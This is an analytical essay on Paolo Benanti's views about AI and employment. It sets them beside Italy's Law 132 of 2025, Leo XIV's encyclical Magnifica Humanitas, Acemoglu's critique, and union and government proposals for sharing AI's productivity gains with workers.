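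The education Benanti wanted was also different from the retraining that Furlan and Treu had proposed at Cagliari. He wanted citizens to learn to judge what AI should be used for, which would not by itself qualify a redundant clerk for another job. He did not propose worker participation, a tax on automation or a basic income in these interviews and reported speeches, though he may have discussed them in his books or Italian newspaper columns. Anthony Granado of the US bishops' conference addressed job losses more directly. McLellan reported that Granado warned at a Vatican conference in October 2024 about replacing large parts of the workforce without any fallback for the people put out of work.

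Benanti was most detailed on regulation. He told Heuer that guardrails for AI should work like seat belts and traffic rules, which prevent accidents without holding back the development of cars. He wanted broad criteria that lawmakers could adjust as the technology changed. He admitted that the UN's advisers had found no way to enforce global rules, because each country is autonomous and there are no global police.

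The seat belt comparison works for a hiring program that wrongly rejects people or a diagnostic tool that misses a tumour. It works badly for job loss, because when an employer buys software to do the work of five clerks and it does, there is no failure for a safety rule to prevent.

His government posts gave him little occasion to draft labour policy. Italy's government asked him to contribute to AI policy documents in 2017, a year before he joined the experts on national strategy. In early 2024, Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni appointed him to lead a commission that, according to the Associated Press, was to recommend ways to protect journalism from disinformation. The commission also studied how to protect Italy's writers. He attended Meloni's meeting with Bill Gates that January. Meloni was worried about AI's effect on the workforce, and Benanti told Horowitz, "She has to run a country."

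### Law 132 of 2025

Italy's parliament passed its first general law on AI, Law 132, in September 2025. Under Article 11, employers who use AI should aim to improve working conditions, protect workers' physical and mental health and raise productivity. They must tell workers that they use it, and they may not use it to discriminate. Article 12 created an observatory at the Labour Ministry to draw up a strategy for AI at work, monitor its effect on the labour market, identify the sectors it affects most and promote training for workers and employers. The law gave the observatory no new money. Benanti now chairs the observatory's ethics committee.

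Other articles come close to his request at Cagliari in 2017 that decisions stay with people. Doctors still make the final decision on treatment. Lawyers, accountants and other professionals may use AI only to support work that remains mainly their own, and they must tell their clients that they use it. Like his remedy, these rules protect the professional's judgement but not the number of jobs.

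The CISL had criticised the bill in May 2025, while it was before the Chamber of Deputies. The union called the provisions on work sparse and said they mostly repeated existing law. It objected that they left out employment services and gave unions no recognised role in the change. It wanted employers to inform workers' representatives before introducing AI systems, and then to consult them. It also asked that a person make the final decision when public job centres use AI to match people to vacancies, especially where someone would lose a benefit for refusing an offer.

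One of the union's objections implies that keeping a human in the loop, which is meant to protect workers, could give employers an excuse not to inform them about a system. The duty to inform workers depends on a 1997 decree, which the CISL said covered only fully automated systems for decisions or monitoring. If a program plans a warehouse's shifts and a supervisor approves the plan, the employer could argue that the system is not fully automated and that he does not have to tell workers about it. The EU's AI Act contains a wider duty for high-risk systems, and the union wanted Italian law brought into line with it.

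Benanti had asked for human control, openness and protection from discrimination, and Law 132 provides some of each. It does not address the concentration of ownership or how firms and workers should divide the gains. He had given his strongest warnings on these subjects, but his proposals on them were his least developed. Parliament had gone a little further in Law 76 of May 2025, which grew out of a CISL proposal. That law allows employees to share in the management, capital and profits of their firms, but it mostly leaves the decision to companies and collective agreements, so a company that buys software and dismisses half its staff need not share the savings with those who remain.

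## 2026: the encyclical on AI and the dispute over what policy should follow

Eight months after Law 132, Leo XIV raised the question of who controls AI near the start of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, and the Vatican released it on 25 May, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026).

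In paragraph 5 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) writes that states used to lead innovation, but private companies, often transnational and richer than many governments, now drive it. He asks for laws to contain the distorting effects of technological power, but says laws are not enough, because people must also ask who holds the power and what they want it for. In paragraph 9 he writes that technology is in practice never neutral, since it takes on the character of those who design, finance, regulate and use it. A scheduling program that a warehouse buys to cut its wage bill will probably differ from one that its packers helped to choose, even if the same AI model runs both.

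In the fourth chapter, Leo XIV discusses the value of work, unemployment, an economy that respects dignity, and the prospects of families and young people. *The Pope Should Have Gone Further on AI* (Acemoglu 2026) quotes his statement that AI promises to take over mundane tasks but often makes workers keep up with the speed and demands of machines, when designers could have fitted the machines to the workers. Leo's statement closely follows a sentence in *Antiqua et Nova*. Like John Paul II's warning about workers who become servants of the machine, it concerns people who still have jobs.

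Leo XIV bases his case for giving workers a voice on the biblical story of Nehemiah, who rebuilt the walls of Jerusalem by assigning each family a section. In paragraph 13, he likewise gives workers a part in the task, alongside employers, scientists and lawmakers. He calls this the logic of subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that higher authorities should leave decisions to the people closest to them where those people can manage. Paragraph 14 adds practices such as responsible design and assessments of a technology's human and social impact. The two paragraphs leave unclear whether an employer must consult staff before buying a system or may explain it to them afterwards.

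The chapter also has a section on "new slaveries". Benanti had complained in 2024 about the underpaid people who trained Western AI systems, but he did not mention them when Decode39 asked him about the encyclical.

### Benanti's reading

Benanti told Decode39 that the encyclical was the culmination of a process lasting several years. He had contributed to that process as scientific director of the Fondazione RenAIssance, which Pope Francis established to work on AI ethics. He did not say that he had drafted any of the encyclical.

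Benanti drew two main demands from it. The first is that a few private actors cannot treat data, platforms and infrastructure as their exclusive property. He based this on the universal destination of goods, the teaching that the goods of the earth are meant for everyone and that private ownership is subject to that purpose. The second, which he derived from subsidiarity, is that a community should have real democratic control over an algorithm's decisions when they affect its life.

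The word "exclusive" is compatible with very different policies, and Benanti didn't choose between them. A government could make a company share its data with competitors, which might lower the price of software for the invented insurance office. It could make the company pay the people who produced the data, so that a clerk earned something from the claims records she had compiled. Or it could tax the company, which would help the clerk only if the state spent the money on people like her.

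When he spoke about present-day work, he listed it alongside areas such as information, justice and health care. He said that AI was already shaping people's access to work, which seems to refer more to hiring software than to a fall in the number of jobs. He also said that companies were deploying these systems "in a structurally irreversible way" and that imbalances of power became harder to correct each year. He presumably meant that deployment was becoming harder to reverse, rather than that regulation would come too late, because he praised the pope for intervening while people could still direct the process.

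### Who owns the software

In September 2026 Benanti gave an example of this dependence in an interview with the German newspaper Welt am Sonntag, reported in Kathpress' *KI-Berater des Papstes*. Someone who has paid €1,000 to €1,500 for a phone owns the metal and glass but has only a licence for the software. The company that sold the phone still owns the software, so it can control how the buyer uses the phone. "We are all part of the game," he said, but we do not decide its rules.

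The example also complicates a description of AI as a tool from that summer. La Nazione's headline on a talk Benanti gave in Tuscany about his book *La nuova logica del dominio* ("The New Logic of Domination") called AI a tool that people should neither sanctify nor demonise, as Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2026) shows. However, someone who buys an ordinary tool, such as a hammer, does not have to accept new terms from its maker the following year.

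Benanti was talking about consumers, and the Kathpress report does not mention wages or jobs, so extending his example to a workplace is an inference, though a fairly natural one. Suppose the insurance office licenses its claims software for €50,000 a year and dismisses five clerks, saving €150,000 a year in wages. Rehiring them would mean paying those wages again and spending perhaps €50,000 on recruiting and training. A supplier with no competitors could therefore raise the fee to €150,000 a year and add a one-off charge of up to €50,000 before the office would do better to rehire. The office could have refused the one-off charge while it still had its clerks.

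The dismissed clerks again get none of the savings, whether the office or its supplier keeps them. The clerks who remain have a different problem, because the supplier can send out an update that cuts the time allowed for a claim from eight minutes to six, possibly without anyone in the office agreeing to it. Benanti's point about licences explains that loss of control well, but it does not yet address workers' share of the gains, since the supplier could be limited without employees receiving any money.

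The dispute over Australian copyright shows a similar gap. According to a letter from rights holders that the News/Media Alliance (2026) published in October, ministers were considering a safe harbour that would let AI developers use copyrighted works if they donated to a fund or reached a set number of deals with rights holders. The signatories objected that this would reverse the usual default by letting companies take material without permission. According to *Se l’Australia diventa un paradiso per violare il copyright* (Terao, 2026), the government seemed to want the change to attract billions in investment and companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

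In an ABC News item of 14 October, Benanti reportedly warned of a new colonialism in this case. The remark is known only in outline, so little can be concluded from it. If he meant that foreign companies take a country's writing as raw material and sell it back as a service, the comparison fits the trade well enough, although Australia is a rich democracy that can refuse the terms. In August, Leo XIV had separately warned Catholic legislators that AI risked becoming a tool of "economic colonialism" (Gioino, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*).

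Even a complete victory for the rights holders might do little for people who write for a living. A newspaper usually owns what its staff reporters produce, so a licence fee goes to the publisher, which may not share it. A fund could pay writers directly if its rules allowed it. Describing the dispute as "colonialism" draws attention to the conflict between countries and foreign companies, and can obscure the conflict between a publisher and its reporters.

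### Present harms and extinction

By September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had issued an appeal about the dangers of AI, and fellow AI company heads Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had quickly endorsed it. An Open.online article, excerpted in Zazoom's *L'apocalisse con l'AI quanto c'è da fidarsi degli allarmi delle Big Tech* (2026), asked why they did not simply stop if the danger was so real. Its headline quoted Benanti as fearing "natural stupidity" more. He used the same phrase in Welt am Sonntag, explaining that he feared the people who control AI.

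LaMiaFinanza, an Italian finance site, criticised him that month for playing down the risk of extinction. The criticism bears on his views on work because it concerns how he ranks the dangers of AI. He has reason to put harms that people already suffer first, and a company that warns of distant catastrophe may draw attention away from its own pricing and contracts. But if he treats the companies' warnings as mere publicity, he somewhat weakens his own, because the rapid progress that worries them would also bring job losses sooner, and he has feared an abrupt change in work since at least 2024.

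### Acemoglu's objection

Acemoglu published his response to the encyclical on 28 May, three days after its release, and other outlets reprinted it in June. He welcomed the letter and agreed that technology is not neutral, but complained that Leo XIV had not questioned the industry's goal of imitating human abilities and automating human tasks.

Acemoglu argues that people and AI achieve more when they complement each other than when AI imitates people, because they learn differently. People learn from a few examples and by trial and error in the world, whereas AI models find patterns in enormous amounts of data. He therefore thinks it is better to aim for an AI diagnostic tool that helps electricians than for an artificial electrician. He rejects the idea that governments can automate first and redistribute later, because, he writes, four decades of digital automation concentrated the gains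 at the top and hollowed out middle-skill jobs, while productivity growth disappointed. He thinks the danger is even greater in poor countries, where a decent job is the only reliable way out of poverty.

*World must carefully consider AI's purpose*, published in Arab News, ends with his four policy proposals: antitrust action against the dominant platforms, public investment in complementary AI, regulation of surveillance and autonomous weapons, and rights for workers and citizens over the data that AI systems depend on.

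The objection is somewhat unfair to the encyclical, since the sentence he quotes about machines and workers is a complaint about design. His own case also depends on machines remaining poor at what people do well, and his claim that AI has yet to show genuine creativity is a poor foundation for long-term policy. If an artificial electrician became as good as a human one and much cheaper, the productivity argument for using AI to complement her work would no longer hold. The remaining reason to keep her in work would be what the work does for her and those around her, which is the reason popes have given since 1981.

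*AI Is Not Another Tower of Babel* (2026), from the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, makes nearly the opposite complaint. It argues that guardrails alone do not produce better health care or higher living standards, and that governments should give more attention to investment and adoption. It compares a focus on guardrails to a food policy concerned almost entirely with contamination, which would leave people hungry. This is a fair criticism of Benanti's seat-belt analogy, since seat belts make a car safer but do not move it. But it doesn't help with distribution, because faster adoption could give patients better care and still put the hospital's clerks out of work.

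Acemoglu's demand for concrete policy applies more strongly to Benanti than to the pope. Benanti does not appear to have answered it publicly, but his Decode39 interview suggests a reply. He said there that the Church's social teaching offers criteria of judgement, not technical solutions. On this view, a pope explains what work is for, and parliaments and unions, who know the local facts, choose the policies. Subsidiarity would even require that division. This is a reasonable defence of an encyclical, which has to apply in very different countries. It is less convincing from Benanti, because he advises the Italian Labour Ministry, which has to choose policies.

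Benanti could also argue that the question of who controls AI comes before the question of how to design it. As long as a few companies decide what to build, they will build what is profitable for them, and pleas for tools that complement workers will have little effect. Acemoglu partly concedes this when he writes that a technology's desirability depends on who controls it. His proposals on antitrust and data rights would serve Benanti's principle about exclusive property quite directly. The main difference between them is public investment, because Benanti has asked for AI that enriches people without saying who should pay to develop it.

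### What the unions and the government proposed

The CISL, the union confederation whose leader had shared the platform with Benanti at Cagliari, drew a more practical programme from the encyclical. In *Magnifica humanitas, un’IA pro-umana è possibile!*, its present general secretary, Fumarola (2026), asks for targeted public incentives to establish pro-worker AI in Italian firms, modelled on earlier national schemes for industrial investment. She also wants a large training plan. Only 45.8 per cent of Italians aged 16 to 74 have at least basic digital skills, against an EU average of 55.5 per cent, and in the South only about 36 per cent of adults do. She argues that if workers have no skills for AI to enhance, an employer's only reason to buy it is to replace them.

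The difficulty with such incentives, as Fumarola herself writes, is that the same tool can support a worker's autonomy or, with minimal changes, be used to monitor her. A ministry therefore could not tell from the software alone whether it was subsidising pro-worker AI. It would have to look at how the firm used the software, perhaps by paying only where management and unions had agreed on the use. That makes her third demand, participation, the most important. She wants negotiation over which tasks to automate, what data to collect and how to redistribute productivity gains. She sees Law 76 of 2025 as a legal starting point but warns that its value depends on what unions manage to bargain for.

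An American example of such an agreement concerns automated beer sellers at Fenway Park, Boston's baseball stadium. Thomas Kochan, a labour scholar at MIT, mediated between the union UNITE HERE and the catering company Aramark. His *Heeding the pope’s call to ensure AI protects human dignity* reports that the food and drink workers won advance notice and consultation, job protections, and fair compensation for those whose jobs automation might affect. Kochan would go further and revive the principle of the "Treaty of Detroit", under which General Motors raised wages in line with the cost of living and national productivity. With inflation at 2 per cent and productivity growth at 1.5 per cent, a clerk on €30,000 would get about €31,050 the next year. Workers would share in productivity gains even if their own employers used no AI, but only while they had a job.

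FIM-CISL, the metalworkers' federation within the CISL, asks for more than its parent body. Its *Manifesto per il governo dell'AI* includes rights to information and consultation when firms introduce AI, an individual right to training hours each year, and a ban on layoffs caused by automation. The federation also calls for a tax on extra profits from AI and shorter working hours without a cut in pay.

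The insurance office shows how the shorter hours might work. With software and a lower fee, it handled 14,000 claims a year and needed seven full-time clerks. All ten clerks could handle the same number by working 28 hours a week instead of 40. At full pay they would cost €300,000 out of an income of €630,000, leaving €330,000 for the owners and suppliers, who had received €200,000 before automation. Everyone would gain, provided the software cost less than the extra €130,000. But a rival that keeps only seven clerks pays €90,000 less in wages and can undercut the office, so a single firm would struggle to sustain the arrangement. A national agreement or a law would have to bind its competitors too.

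The ban on layoffs would not help young people who never get hired, the group that lost most in the American payroll data. FIM-CISL seems aware of this, because it also wants public support for entry-level hiring. The tax would be hard to calculate, because an office's profit may rise due to its software, a good manager or a competitor's bankruptcy, and its accounts will not show how much each contributed. If the gains have gone to a foreign supplier, there may be little extra profit in Italy to tax.

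The manifesto comes closest to Benanti's work in its discussion of the "human in the loop", which FIM-CISL calls a social institution and compares to the recognised foreman, the responsible engineer and the safety authority. In this account, the person in the loop holds a position and has some authority to say no, unlike a clerk who only clicks "approve".

The government's proposals were vaguer. Alessio Butti, the undersecretary responsible for innovation, said in October 2026 that Italy should begin to plan "a sort of social safety net" so that large investments in AI would not reduce employment, and he thought this might need legislation. Zazoom's *Butti Il mondo del lavoro cambia bisogna ripensare al welfare del futuro* (2026), which excerpts his remarks from the news site Periodico Daily, also reported that the government was working on measures with INPS, the national social security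 institute. A safety net normally pays people after they have lost their jobs, whereas Butti described one that would prevent those losses. A wage subsidy for firms that keep their staff might do that, but a better unemployment benefit would not, and it would leave the harm that John Paul II thought money could not repair.

The table sets these proposals beside the nearest statement by Benanti.

| Proposal | Supporters | Nearest statement by Benanti |
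|---|---|---|
| Antitrust action | Acemoglu | Computing power is concentrated in a few private hands without democratic accountability |
| Rights over data | Acemoglu | Data should not be the exclusive property of a few companies |
| Public money for complementary AI | Acemoglu, Fumarola | AI tools should enrich people; no statement found on funding |
| Consultation before AI enters a workplace | Fumarola, FIM-CISL, Kochan | Communities should have democratic control over algorithmic decisions that affect them |
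| Shorter hours at the same pay | FIM-CISL | None found |
| Tax on extra profits from AI | FIM-CISL | None found |
| A new social safety net | Butti | None found |

One of FIM-CISL's demands is for decrees that would give unions and employers seats in the Labour Ministry's observatory on AI, whose ethics committee Benanti chairs. He has asked for democratic control over algorithms that affect communities, which arguably include workforces, but no statement from him on the seats was found.
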